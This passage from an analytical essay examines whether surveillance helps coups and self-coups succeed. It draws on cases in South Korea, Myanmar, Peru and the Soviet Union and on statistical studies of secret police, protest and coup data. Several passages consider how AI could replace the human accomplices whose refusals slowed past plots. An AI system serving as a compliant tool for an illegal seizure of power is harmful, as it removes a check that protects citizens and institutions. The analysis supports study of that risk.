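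Chun also led Hanahoe, a secret society of officers, many of them his classmates from the military academy. Jeong planned to move him and other members to less important posts. On 12 December, before the transfers took place, Chun's men went to Jeong's residence and, without the president's authorisation, arrested him for alleged involvement in the assassination. Several generals likely to resist, including Jang Tae-wan, the capital's garrison commander, were away from their troops when the shooting began because Chun had invited them to dinner that evening.

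Jang got back to his headquarters and started telephoning for help. According to Korean histories of the night, the Security Command's staff listened to calls between headquarters and the field, so Chun's group soon learned which units the loyal generals were asking for. The command also had officers attached to those units who could reach the commanders separately and urge them to stay put. Jang's own garrison included two security groups that sided with Chun.

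One loyal force, the 9th Special Forces Brigade, set out for Seoul. Generals at army headquarters called it back after the rebels agreed by telephone that both sides would withdraw, but the rebels broke the agreement. Their 1st Special Forces Brigade entered the city and took the defence ministry and army headquarters, and a regiment of the 9th Division, whose commander belonged to Hanahoe, came to support them. Other rebel soldiers arrested the head of the special forces and killed his aide, Major Kim Oh-rang. By morning Chun's group controlled the army.

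Wiretaps helped Chun's rebels identify the commanders they had to stop, but the rebels relied largely on false promises and old friendships to stop them. The generals at headquarters also feared a battle in the middle of Seoul, as Singh's theory would predict. The losing side had reason to emphasize the wiretaps, which made its defeat look less like the result of indecision. Surveillance probably mattered because the contest was close. If the loyal brigade had kept going for another hour, knowing about its movements might not have helped Chun.

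The night also qualifies the argument that private messages are a poor substitute for a national broadcast. In Seoul the outcome depended on perhaps a dozen commanders with troops near the capital. Chun's group could telephone all of them and listen in on their calls to one another, and the public heard nothing until the coup was over. With so few people to coordinate, control of the telephone network could do much of what a broadcast does in other coups.

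A Seoul court sentenced Chun to death in 1996, an appeals court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and South Korea's Supreme Court upheld his conviction for mutiny and insurrection in April 1997. President Choi had approved Jeong's arrest at about five in the morning, after the rebels had taken the capital, and had written the time beside his signature. The judges did not accept that his approval made the arrest lawful. They did not need to determine how much eavesdropping had contributed to Chun's success.

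Chun took another nine months to become president, and the Security Command was at least as useful to him in that period. In April 1980 he made himself acting head of the KCIA as well. His group extended martial law in May and crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju, where the command's agents mixed with the protesters in plain clothes. That November the command summoned the owners of newspapers and broadcasters and made them sign away their companies. Records about people's lives and loyalties are valuable for consolidating power in this way, which takes months and deals with people one at a time.

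### Fifteen people to find, Seoul 2024

The Security Command continued after Chun under a series of new names, and by 2024 it was called the Defense Counterintelligence Command. *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* (Bahk, 2026) reports that people in power had often used it to gather information on their political opponents because it lacked proper checks.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Within minutes the counterintelligence commander, Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, telephoned the national police chief, Jo Ji-ho, and asked him to locate the people on a list. Jo described the call to a parliamentary committee six days later, the Asia Business Daily reported. The list included the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, a former chief justice and another former Supreme Court judge. In a second call Yeo added Han Dong-hoon, the leader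 of Yoon's own party. Jo recalled about fifteen names in all.

One of them was reportedly a serving judge, Kim Dong-hyun, who had acquitted Lee in a perjury case the month before. Jo's lawyer said Kim was on the president's arrest list, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon ordered arrest of judge*. The Supreme Court expressed "grave concern" and called for a swift investigation.

Hong Jang-won, first deputy director of the civilian intelligence service, told the chairman of parliament's intelligence committee that Yeo had also read him a list of people to arrest and asked for help tracking them. According to Hong's account in The Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Commander Requests Police Agency to Confirm 'Politician Locations'*, Yeo said the arrest team had already left but did not know where its targets were. Hong later testified that he did not help.

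Jo says he refused because tracking someone's location requires a court warrant and he had none. He was already under suspicion when he gave this explanation, so he had a strong interest in being believed. Three days earlier, the police had told an opposition lawmaker's office that they had taken no action because the request needed legal judgement. That account describes an unanswered request rather than a flat refusal, although the effect that night was the same.

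Jo did not refuse everything. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to 12 years in prison because his police had blocked lawmakers from entering parliament, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-hyun, Noh Sang-won and Others Sentenced to Prison* (2026). The same day, the court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It acquitted another police official, finding it hard to conclude that he had cooperated with the arrest plans even if he knew of them. Jo's conduct suggests that a specific and familiar legal requirement can stop an official who is otherwise willing to cooperate. Police officers routinely request phone locations and know what paperwork they need, but few had ever received an order to surround parliament under martial law.

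The command lacked people as well as information. The Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Officer Testifies* reports the testimony of Kim Dae-woo, who ran the command's investigations unit. Kim said Yeo had told him of a request for 100 investigators from the defence ministry and 100 from the police. Yeo dictated 14 names to him, and when Kim asked what the charges were, Yeo said he didn't know. Kim understood that he was to have the 14 seized and transferred, but he denied ordering his own men to arrest anyone and said he had expected the police to do it. In August 2026 a court sentenced him to five years (Financial News, 2026).

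Live locations for the people on Yeo's list might not have changed the outcome. Lifting martial law required a majority of parliament's 300 members. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of them had reached the chamber, some by climbing the perimeter wall, and all 190 voted to lift it. To prevent a majority, the plotters would have had to keep 40 of those members away. Arresting everyone on the list would not have been enough, particularly as several of them were not members. Everyone also knew the lawmakers were heading to parliament, so live locations would have been most useful in the first hour, when soldiers might have caught Lee, Han and the speaker on the road. News of those arrests might have persuaded other members to stay at home, but it might equally have brought larger crowds to the gates.

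The troops at parliament and the election commission withdrew soon after the vote. In September 2026 a first-instance court sentenced Yeo to 18 years, the longest term among five commanders. He was convicted partly for trying to arrest politicians, including Lee, now the president. The court found that Yeo knew from his meetings with Yoon that the purpose was illegal, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

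Another of Yoon's plans that night, to cut off power and water to certain media outlets, still depended on people to enforce it. A court found in February 2026 that the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, had received these instructions in a document and passed them on to the head of the fire service. According to Financial News' *Lee Sang-min sentenced to 7 years in first trial* (2026), nobody carried them out, and the judges noted that local fire stations were not ready to do so. They sentenced Lee to seven years for his part in the insurrection but acquitted him of abusing his authority over the fire chief.

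Two senior officials had therefore handled the order, but their subordinates did not carry it out. It is unclear whether any of them refused. Martial law lasted only about six hours, so slow preparation by fire crews would have had the same effect as refusal. If the ministry could have disconnected an outlet through software, the minister's compliance might have been enough. The case is a clear historical example of the difference between enforcement by software and enforcement that requires someone to drive to a building and turn a valve.

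Many of these judgments could still change. Yoon's life sentence was under appeal in September 2026. In November, the Supreme Court sent the former prime minister's case back to an appeals court, according to The Korea Times' *Top court overturns 15-year prison term for ex-PM Han over martial law* (2026). In a separate case in December, an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison and Yeo to 10 over drone flights into North Korea. It found that the flights were meant to create a pretext for martial law by provoking the North, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The leader in Forethought's self-coup scenario also uses a manufactured foreign threat to obtain emergency powers.

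The government did close the command. Bahk (2026), in *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters*, confirms that its successor was established on 31 July 2026 and inaugurated on 3 August. The reform divides the old command's counterintelligence, security inspections and criminal investigations among three organisations. It also adds an external inspector general, a committee of civilian experts and regular reports to parliament.

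The ministry's most important change may be abolishing the monitoring of military personnel. That monitoring was why the command knew so much about the army, and why earlier presidents thought it could protect them from the army. South Korea has tried something similar before. In 2018 it replaced the same agency after the discovery that officers had drafted martial law plans during the previous year's presidential impeachment. By 2022 the agency had "counterintelligence" in its name, and in 2024 it helped a president impose martial law.

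### Interception before the coup in Myanmar

Unlike Yeo, who had to ask other agencies for locations, Myanmar's generals had reportedly arranged direct access. Reuters reported in May 2021 that in the months before the coup of 1 February, officials had ordered telephone and internet companies to install interception equipment. People at the companies said it would let the army listen to calls, read messages and track users without the companies' help. The orders came from a ministry of the elected civilian government, where former officers held senior posts. One source said the companies understood that the army would be in control.

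In December 2020, Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran one of Myanmar's largest mobile networks, publicly warned about plans to give the authorities direct access to operators' systems without case-by-case approval. After the 2021 coup, it said that activating the interception equipment would conflict with its values, and it decided to leave the country. In 2022 it sold the business, which had about 18 million customers, to a Lebanese investment group and a local partner with reported links to the military. The buyers acquired the company's records as well as its network. The army could therefore have obtained the same data either by ordering the operator to provide it or through the new owners.

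It is hard to show that interception helped the army take power. The constitution already gave the commander-in-chief control of the defence, home affairs and border ministries and a quarter of the seats in parliament. The elected leaders were in the capital for the opening of the new parliament, and many of the lawmakers were in a government housing compound that soldiers could surround. Reuters' sources also said that soldiers entered data centres that night, cut cables and held resisting technicians at gunpoint. If the army had been confident in its new interception equipment, it might have left the networks running and listened.

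The equipment was probably more useful for holding power than for taking it, although the public evidence does not show whom the army caught with it. It did not stop doctors, teachers, bank staff and railway workers from going on strike within days. An army can use tracking to find the organisers of a strike, but it still needs people to do the strikers' work. After soldiers had killed hundreds of protesters, the resistance turned into a civil war that the army was still fighting years later.

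Myanmar's case shows a risk of the systems that governments build for lawful interception, meaning wiretapping under legal authority. The proper ministry issued the formal order, and the companies had little basis for refusing it. Once the army seized the government, it would not have needed to capture the equipment separately.

### What Montesinos paid for in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army captain turned lawyer, ran Peru's National Intelligence Service for most of the 1990s without formally heading it. President Alberto Fujimori, who had won a free election in 1990, carried out a self-coup on 5 April 1992, closing Congress and suspending the courts. The army's support mattered far more that day than wiretapping did.

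Montesinos had already been using his knowledge of individual officers to place allies in important commands. That November General Jaime Salinas Sedó and other officers planned to remove Fujimori and restore the constitution, but the government arrested them first. A count of coups that monitoring prevented might well include this one, even though the plotters were trying to undo an illegal seizure of power.

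Keeping the appearance of democracy took longer and cost money. Montesinos kept unusually careful records of whom he bribed, with written contracts, receipts and secretly filmed videos. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido (2004) used them in *How to Subvert Democracy* to compare what he paid for different kinds of protection:

| Recipients | Approximate total per month |
|---|---|
| Judges | $250,000 |
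| Opposition politicians | Less than $300,000 |
| Television channels | More than $3 million |

Montesinos's typical bribe to a television owner was about a hundred times what he paid a judge or politician. A single channel received around $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. McMillan and Zoido infer that he feared television more than any other check on the government, since he was willing to pay the most to disable it.

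The size of a bribe also depends on what the recipient could earn elsewhere, and the owner of a television station is usually much richer than a judge. McMillan and Zoido add that Montesinos needed only enough politicians for a majority in Congress, so if one asked for too much he could approach another. But he needed every important channel. Since any one that stopped cooperating could expose the rest, each owner could demand a great deal.

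One owner, Baruch Ivcher, had refused. In 1997 his channel reported that the intelligence service was tapping the phones of journalists and politicians. The government then stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship, and he lost control of the channel because foreigners could not legally own a television station. Montesinos had learned a good deal from wiretaps, but he used a citizenship register and a compliant court to silence this channel.

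Montesinos never bribed Canal N, a small cable channel. On 14 September 2000 it showed one of his own videos, in which he handed $15,000 to an opposition congressman who was changing sides. The larger channels then showed it too. Two days later Fujimori announced that he would close the intelligence service and call new elections in which he would not stand. By the end of November both men had left the country and Congress had removed Fujimori from office.

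Montesinos made the videos so that the people he bribed could not turn against him. But the videos also documented his own crimes, and someone with access to the archive passed a copy to his opponents. A president with a modern monitoring system would also risk an insider leaking evidence against him if the system logged his requests, though he might be able to turn the logs off.

Fujimori's regime in Peru bought the cooperation of the courts, Congress and most of television for less than $4 million a month, which is very little for a government. Replacing these people with obedient AI would therefore have saved it little money. The greater benefit would have been that AI, unlike human accomplices, has no reason to keep incriminating videos of the people it works for.

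### Beria and the limits of a secret police

Lavrentiy Beria is the usual counter-example. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria took charge of an interior ministry that combined the ordinary police with the secret police. The ministry guarded the Kremlin, ran senior officials' telephone lines, and had its own troops. No one in the other cases had a stronger combination of surveillance and force, but Beria was arrested less than four months after Stalin's death.

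Nikita Khrushchev organised Beria's arrest. By his own account, he approached the other members of the ruling Presidium one at a time, beginning with those he trusted most. Marshal Voroshilov responded by loudly praising Beria, apparently because he thought someone might be listening. The defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, brought armed officers into the Kremlin in official cars that Beria's guards did not search. On 26 June, during a meeting of the Presidium, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and several other officers came in from the next room and arrested Beria.

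Beria's captors waited until after dark to move him because the guards outside still belonged to his ministry. Army tanks entered Moscow in case the ministry's troops tried to free him, but they did not. One of his deputies, Sergei Kruglov, took over the ministry the same day. In December a closed court sentenced Beria to death, and he was shot.

Much of this account comes from the memoirs of the plotters, who contradict one another about who said and did what. They also had strong reasons to claim that Beria was about to seize power himself, for which there is little good evidence. The outline is not in doubt, however, and it shows several weaknesses in a powerful surveillance agency. The plotters saw one another every day at work, so their meetings looked normal. They were few, they wrote little down, and they told the officers what was happening only at the last moment. The secrecy calculation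 predicts that this kind of plot will survive even under close monitoring.

Fear of Beria had also given his colleagues a common interest. Malenkov, Molotov and Khrushchev disagreed about much else, but each had reason to think Beria held a file on him. A rival who knows everyone's secrets can be a greater threat than one who knows only a few, so people may act against him early.

The ministry's staff accepted Kruglov's appointment. They had worked for Beria because he was the minister, and they worked for Kruglov for the same reason. Surveillance agencies tend to be obedient, which helps a chief who has formal authority but is of little use to one who has just lost it.

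### What separated success from failure

| Case | Who controlled the surveillance | Armed support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beria, 1953 | Beria | Ministry troops, but not the army | Arrested before any open bid |
| Kim Jae-gyu, October 1979 | Kim | A few agents | Under arrest within hours |
| Chun, December 1979 | Chun | Friends commanding troops near Seoul | Took the army overnight and the presidency nine months later |
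| Fujimori, 1992 | Montesinos, his ally | The army | Succeeded, then fell in 2000 |
| Myanmar, 2021 | The army, reportedly | The army | Took the government but faced civil war |
| Yoon, 2024 | Several agencies, some of which did not help | Troops who withdrew after the vote | Failed in about six hours |

Armed support explains these results better than surveillance does. Everyone who succeeded had soldiers willing to act, and everyone who failed lacked or lost them. Chun and Kim are the most useful comparison because they acted seven weeks apart in the same city, under the same laws and with the same telephone network. Both ran agencies that could listen to powerful people, but Chun also had classmates who commanded brigades.

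Kim's case shows that surveillance cannot replace armed support, but Chun's suggests that it can make limited support more effective. Chun needed only a few units to arrive and a few others to stay away, and listening to the army's calls helped him keep those others away. It probably helped him most in the middle of the night, when neither side had clearly won. Surveillance would have added less in Lima in 1992, when almost the whole army was on one side.

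Timing also mattered. Khrushchev moved before Beria expected it, and Chun moved before Jeong could transfer him. Beria and Jeong were both lawful officeholders whose large organisations were slow to respond once their chiefs were missing. A system that predicted such moves might have saved either man, but only if someone loyal to him was reading its reports, and the agency responsible for warning Jeong was the one that arrested him.

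The 2024 Korean case differs from the 1979 one mainly in whose cooperation the agency needed. In 1979 the Security Command could listen in on the army without outside help. Its successor in 2024 wanted the locations of civilians, which phone companies held and would normally release only to investigators following a legal procedure. Yeo had to telephone two other agencies, and neither helped. If his command could have searched a national location database directly, it would still have legally needed a warrant, but no one outside the command could have insisted on one.

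That would have solved only part of his problem, because he also needed people to make the arrests. Kim Dae-woo's evidence suggests that he was counting on 200 investigators from elsewhere. Even if the search had taken seconds, the arrests would still have taken hours. AI that sorted records and located people would therefore have replaced the helpers who were easiest to replace. To do without the others, Yoon would have needed machines that could detain people, or enforcement systems that could stop lawmakers from travelling to parliament and telling the public to join them. Nobody stopped Lee from broadcasting his journey to parliament live from his phone.

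Surveillance was more consistently useful after each seizure than during it. Chun's command helped him subdue the press and the opposition over the following months, and Montesinos used his agency for eight years. Myanmar's army may have been preparing to use surveillance in the same way. This supports Church's fear that surveillance could make a tyrant hard to remove, though Fujimori's fall and Myanmar's civil war show that it does not make removal impossible.

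### What six cases cannot settle

Historians remember these agencies because something dramatic happened to them. Dozens of countries had powerful secret police in the same decades, and most of their chiefs never tried to seize power, or left no evidence that they had considered it. The six cases alone therefore cannot show whether running such an agency makes an attempt more likely. Their success rate is also uninformative. Three of the six ended with the plotters in power, which is close to the rate for coups in general, but a list chosen to include both famous successes and famous counter-examples will come out near the middle anyway.

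The cases also overlap, since Chun and Yeo headed the same institution and Yoon's officers prepared a joint investigation headquarters of the kind that had given Chun his authority. Many of the lawmakers who climbed the wall in 2024 were old enough to remember what Chun had done. That memory may explain their speed as much as any feature of South Korea's surveillance laws does, and people in another country might have responded more slowly.

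Some of the evidence comes from witnesses with a stake in how events are described. Jo and Kim Dae-woo described their own conduct while facing prosecution, Khrushchev wrote about a rival he had helped destroy, and the companies in Myanmar wanted to show they had no choice. Courts have tested the Korean accounts more thoroughly than historians have been able to test the others. But a criminal court can convict a commander of attempting an arrest without deciding whether better data would have let him succeed.

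All six cases are also weaker evidence about what today's linked monitoring systems can do than about how people behave, such as how a police chief reacts to an unfamiliar order or how quickly a ministry accepts a new minister.

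## Statistical studies of monitoring, coups and protest

Studies with large samples can include surveillance agencies that never took part in a struggle for power and the many years without a coup attempt. These studies suggest that dictatorships with secret police face fewer coup attempts and less protest. There is much less evidence about self-coups, and nearly all the data come from periods when surveillance relied on informers and paper files.

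### Counting coups

Researchers disagree about how many coups there have been. Singh counted 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Albrecht and two co-authors later built a dataset that separates coups led by senior officers from other coups. An extended version lists 488 attempts between 1950 and 2022, of which 237 succeeded. That version covers 22 more years than Singh's list but has only 17 more attempts, so the two must define a coup differently.

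The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has the largest list, with 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. It includes 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Updates in 2025 and 2026 added 161 of these events, about one in seven. A successful coup is hard to overlook, so the events still missing are probably mostly failed attempts and conspiracies.

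Surveillance should work by stopping plots early, so the plots that never become coup attempts matter most for judging it. In a dataset of attempts, a year in which the police broke up a plot looks the same as a year with no plot. Adding conspiracies to the data could show how surveillance works. If the police mainly catch plotters, known conspiracies should rise as attempts fall, but if they mainly deter officers from plotting, both should fall. However, rulers also invent conspiracies to justify purges, so a rise would be hard to interpret.

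### Secret police and coup attempts

The most direct test is in a doctoral thesis, *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, for which Choulis (2021) compiled a worldwide list of secret police organisations and compared it with coup attempts in autocracies between 1950 and 2010. Secret police existed in 34% of country-years (one country in one year), and coup attempts occurred in 270 of 4,412, or 6.1%.

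Choulis used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event while holding others constant. The odds of an attempt were roughly half as high when a country had had secret police the year before. The drop in yearly risk depended on what else the model included:

| Other factors in the model | Country-years | Drop in yearly coup risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
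| Income and military spending | 2,553 | 4.0 points | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| Also army size and political instability | 2,481 | 4.4 points | 1.4 to 7.4 |
| Also rival armed forces | 2,016 | 2.7 points | 0.5 to 4.8 |

If these estimates reflect cause and effect, secret police prevented between 40 and 67 coup attempts in the 1,512 country-years in which they existed. Roughly half of those attempts would have failed anyway.

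Choulis argues that secret police work mainly by disrupting plots while officers are still planning them. In 1965, for example, Bulgaria's secret police intercepted the communications of army hardliners plotting against the country's leader, Todor Zhivkov, and arrested them before they could act. The regressions offer some support for this explanation, since rival armed forces, which a ruler keeps to fight off a coup once it has started, had no clear effect on the number of attempts.

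However, the regressions cannot separate the effects of surveillance from those of terror. An organisation counted as secret police only if it targeted political opponents, answered directly to the ruler, kept its members and operations secret, specialised in political intelligence and used violent methods such as torture. An agency that only watched people would not qualify, so the estimates don't show what a camera network or a linked database would do by itself.

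The measure also does not account for size. Romania's Securitate had about 42,000 informers in 1951 and about 450,000 in 1989, but both years count as "yes". Choulis had little alternative, because reliable numbers are rare. Estimates of the staff of Iran's Savak in the mid-1970s range from 3,120 to 60,000. The list also relies mostly on English-language sources, which probably cover some regions better than others.

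All the countries in the sample were autocracies, which the underlying dataset defines as regimes whose rulers came to power by undemocratic means. The best statistical evidence that monitoring prevents seizures of power is therefore evidence only that it protects rulers who seized power themselves or inherited it from someone who had. Choulis's data cannot show whether monitoring also protects elected governments.

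### Who creates a secret police

A simple comparison of rulers with and without a secret police can understate how effective these agencies are, because frightened rulers have more reason to create one. It will overstate their effectiveness if the rulers who create them are usually secure and wealthy.

Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians of the Regime*, studied rulers' decisions about whether to create a secret police in 120 autocracies between 1951 and 2018. They found only 31 cases of a ruler creating one, in 29 countries. To find out which of 44 possible predictors mattered, they used the LASSO, a statistical method that drops predictors that add little.

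Rulers were more likely to create a secret police when they faced organised opposition movements, protests or international rivals, and when coups had succeeded in neighbouring countries. They were also more likely to if they had already concentrated power in their own hands and spent heavily on the military. A regime's own history of coup attempts was not among the predictors that remained. Mehrl and colleagues conclude that rulers create secret police to prevent threats from developing, and seldom do so once a crisis has begun.

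This makes it somewhat less likely that Choulis is simply measuring how rulers react to recent coups. But it raises another difficulty, because a ruler with great personal power may be harder to overthrow with or without a secret police. Choulis's main models control for income and military spending but not for personal power.

The evidence that threats matter is also weaker than the evidence about resources and personal power. The estimate for successful coups nearby is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, while the estimate for personal power is about twice its standard error. Thirty-one cases are very few for choosing among 44 predictors, and standard errors calculated after such a selection tend to make the results look more certain than they are.

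Choulis tried several ways to address the selection problem, including comparing each country with itself over time, and still found that secret police were linked to fewer coup attempts. One check used time trends to predict which countries would have secret police. That check is valid only if the trends affect coups solely through secret police, which is doubtful because coup risk changes over time for many reasons.

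Even if the average effect is real, it helps little in judging a particular country. Choulis's model ranked country-years by coup risk with a score of about 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without information about secret police, it scored about 0.76. Coups are also so rare that a decade without an attempt is weak evidence that a government's surveillance works. At a yearly risk of 6.1%, a country has a 53% chance of going ten years without an attempt. Reducing the risk to 2.1% raises that chance to 81%.

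### Once a coup has begun

Singh's data suggest that coups from the top of the army succeed more than twice as often as those from the bottom. This makes it harder to judge monitoring by the success rate of coups. Suppose generals launch 50 plots, each with a 70% chance of success, and junior officers launch 50, each with a 30% chance, so that half of all plots succeed. If surveillance then stops half of the junior officers' plots and none of the generals', the success rate rises to 57%, even though the number of successful coups falls from 50 to about 43. The success rate may also hide the effect of monitoring if, as Capozza argues, plotters wait for good odds.

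Some researchers try to correct for this by modelling the decision to attempt a coup together with its outcome. The working paper *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* uses two linked equations, one for whether plotters try and one for whether they succeed, which allows for hidden factors that affect both, such as an unusually disloyal army. The method works well only with a variable that influences whether plotters try but not whether they succeed. Such a variable is hard to find because plotters consider nearly everything that affects their chances.

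After a coup begins, monitoring might help plotters find the leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, collected data on what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and capture was less likely when the regime had a presidential guard. But plotters may also capture a leader because they are already winning and the guards have given up, so the link between capture and success does not show how much their chances would improve with better location data.

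Dictatorships that control the media tightly also experience fewer coup attempts, and those attempts are less likely to succeed. The difference in success comes mainly from coups meant to replace a whole regime rather than just its leader. A likely explanation is that officers under heavy censorship cannot easily judge how strong the regime is, and plotters struggle to take control of public information. These data do not directly test Singh's theory, which might suggest the opposite because a single state channel is valuable to anyone who captures it. They measure how strictly a regime controls the media, not how many channels plotters would have to seize.

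Causation could also run in the other direction. Bjornskov, Freytag and Gutmann (2022), in *Coups and the Dynamics of Media Freedom*, cite evidence that governments harass the media more once coup plots become known. Censorship would then tend to be heavier where coups are more likely, so media control might protect against coups more than it appears to.

A study of a different kind of openness seems to point the other way. In GIJN's *What Makes Governments Resistant to Coups?*, the political scientists James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland describe their measure of how much credible economic data 125 governments published between 1980 and 2010. Autocracies that published more than the median lost fewer leaders to coups. They also had more protest and were more likely to become democracies. The most open quarter of democracies had no irregular removals of leaders between 1980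 and 2004.

Hollyer and his co-authors argue that good information lets citizens judge how many others are dissatisfied, which makes them more willing to protest. This makes coup plotters warier, they argue, because a crowd might defend the ruler or use the coup as a chance to overthrow the whole regime. Boleslavsky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a model of press freedom, in which better-informed citizens protect a ruler from coups but are more dangerous to the ruler in other ways.

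The findings on secrecy and openness do not necessarily conflict, because a government can publish its inflation figures and still censor television news. Officers may be discouraged from attempting coups both by censorship, which hides the regime's weaknesses, and by published statistics, which make the public's reaction harder to control. But richer countries tend to publish more data and have fewer coups, and the charts in the GIJN article do not adjust for wealth. A better test would include both censorship and the publication of statistics in the same model.

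### Secret police and protest

A coup can also fail because the public resists it, and a successful one can lead to years of opposition. In *Preventing Dissent*, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024) examined protest in 111 non-democracies between 1962 and 2010. They used a protest index that combines eight datasets and compared each country with itself at other times, controlling for changes that affected every country in the same year.

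Choulis and colleagues found that countries had less protest in years when they had secret police. The difference was 0.27 points on the index, which is larger than the drop in Estonia after independence in 1991. The estimate was less precise when they compared years within a single regime instead of within a country. New regimes often dissolve the secret police they inherit, so part of the 0.27-point difference may come from other changes that a new regime brings.

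Evidence from within countries complicates this result. In communist Poland, areas with secret police officers had more protest but less sabotage, according to PoliSciData's *Secret Police Boosted Protests—But Curbed Sabotage in Communist Poland*. This may be because visible officers angered people but made it harder to organise in secret. Coup plots depend on secrecy, so they resemble sabotage more than street protest. If the Polish pattern holds elsewhere, surveillance would hinder coup plotters more reliably than protesters.

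Many scholars have thought that rulers must choose between preventing coups and managing popular unrest. Greitens, in *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, argues that autocrats have to design their security forces for one or the other. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part II* describes research by Davenport and others suggesting that a harsh response to dissent helps prevent coups but can cause enough outrage to start a revolution.

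Secret police may make that choice easier, since Choulis and his co-authors link them to fewer coup attempts and less protest. They may also become less violent as people learn to fear them. In *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, Mehrl and Choulis (2023) found that secret police are associated with more physical repression mainly when they are still building a reputation or competing with rival agencies. They found no such link for older agencies without rivals. Little visible violence is therefore poor evidence that a surveillance agency is harmless, because people may have stopped taking risks.

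Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman's *AI-tocracy* (2023) comes closest to testing a modern monitoring system. It links data on local unrest in China since the early 2010s to records of government contracts with AI companies. Unrest led local authorities to buy more facial recognition technology, and those purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won contracts later innovated more and were more likely to export their products, so one government's demand for surveillance technology may make it easier for other governments to obtain.

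The Chinese evidence is more relevant to AI than the secret police data, but it concerns local crowds rather than officers plotting against the national leadership. It is also hard to isolate the effect of the software, because police who buy cameras after a protest may also send more officers and arrest the organisers.

### Broadcasting after power has changed hands

A broadcast network can intensify repression without collecting any information about its listeners. Gehlbach's *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* presents a working paper by Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth on the spread of Soviet radio before the Great Terror of 1937–38. Using county records from 1920 to 1940, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength went with about 40% more arrests and a 20% rise in the share of arrested people who were executed.

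*Media Exposure and Regime Support Under Competitive Authoritarianism* (2017) examined newspapers and radio in South Korea between 1961 and 1972, under Park Chung Hee. People with more access to the media were more opposed to Park, but only while state control of the media was weaker. Under stronger control, greater access was associated with neither more opposition nor more support, which suggests that censorship was more effective at blocking criticism than at winning people over.

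One experiment happened to test radio during a coup. Jaimie Bleck and Kristin Michelitch had planned to study voting in rural Mali, and in January 2012 they gave solar-powered radios to women and low-status men in five randomly chosen villages. They gave flashlights to the same groups in five other villages. Soldiers overthrew the government in March, and the election never took place. The researchers returned that summer and surveyed more than 600 people.

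The early results appeared in the University of Notre Dame's *Giving Voice to the Voiceless in Rural Mali*. People with radios learned and shared more political information. Women were less likely to adopt village leaders' opinions automatically, while men became less decisive in their opinions. Radio also seemed to make national identity more important to people relative to ethnic identity. That might help any government in the capital, including a junta, but identifying with the nation is not the same as supporting the soldiers who had taken over.

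Random assignment makes this the strongest design of any study here, because the villages with radios should not otherwise have differed systematically from those without. But people in the same village influence one another, so the 600 interviews are not independent, and the experiment is effectively a comparison of five villages with five others. It also took place far from the barracks, among people who had little influence on whether the coup succeeded.

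### Self-coups in the data

The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright reported in Asia Times in December 2024 that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. A third of the 46 attempts took place in the most recent decade.

Elected leaders begin with control of the government, which probably explains much of their success. They can also choose when to act, and those who expect the army or their own party to desert them usually don't try. The high rate therefore doesn't mean that any president who tried would have an 80% chance of succeeding. With only 46 cases, the rate would change by 11 percentage points if five had ended differently.

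Over half of these attempts targeted the courts or the legislature, and about 40% tried to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Judges, legislators and candidates are the sort of people a monitoring system collects information on. When self-coups failed, it was usually because military and party leaders defected. A president who could read their messages might know beforehand whom to threaten or replace. But no study in this literature tests whether better surveillance makes self-coups more common or more successful.

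Self-coups and digital surveillance both increased over the past decade, which is only weak evidence of a link between them. Chin and Wright suspect that self-coups increased because international punishment of coups weakened and politics became more centred on individual leaders.

Such a link is difficult to find in the usual datasets. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list of coups Choulis used, count attempts to remove the chief executive, and a self-coup leaves the chief executive in place. A year in which a ruler arrested the judges and dissolved parliament could therefore appear in Choulis's data as coup-free. A secret police that helped the ruler do this while deterring officers from attempting coups would appear completely successful at preventing coups.

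Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, drew on eight existing datasets and found many disagreements over what counts as a self-coup. His own list of 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 is longer than Chin and Wright's, partly because it includes those by leaders who were not democratically elected.

Counting only illegal acts as coups can also hide the influence of surveillance. Chin and Wright exclude Bolivia's 2017 extension of presidential term limits because the courts approved it. This is a reasonable way to define a coup, but a leader with damaging files on enough judges could obtain the same kind of approval, and more effective blackmail would make the case less likely to appear in the data.

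*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis with data from 1945 to 2024, found that leaders who extend their own rule through a self-coup stay in office significantly longer than leaders who take power in a coup. Leaders who carry out self-coups have usually been in office for some time already, so part of the difference may reflect political skill or a weak opposition that predated the self-coup.

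### When protection from plotters frees a ruler

A ruler who is safe from the army can take more from everyone else. Timoneda's study of dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 found that dictators rapidly gained personal power after a failed coup, because the attempt gave them both a reason and an opportunity to weaken their allies. Mehrl and colleagues found that rulers with more personal power are more likely to create a secret police, and Choulis found that countries with a secret police have fewer coup attempts. Together the studies suggest that a ruler who survives one attempt may become steadily harder to remove.

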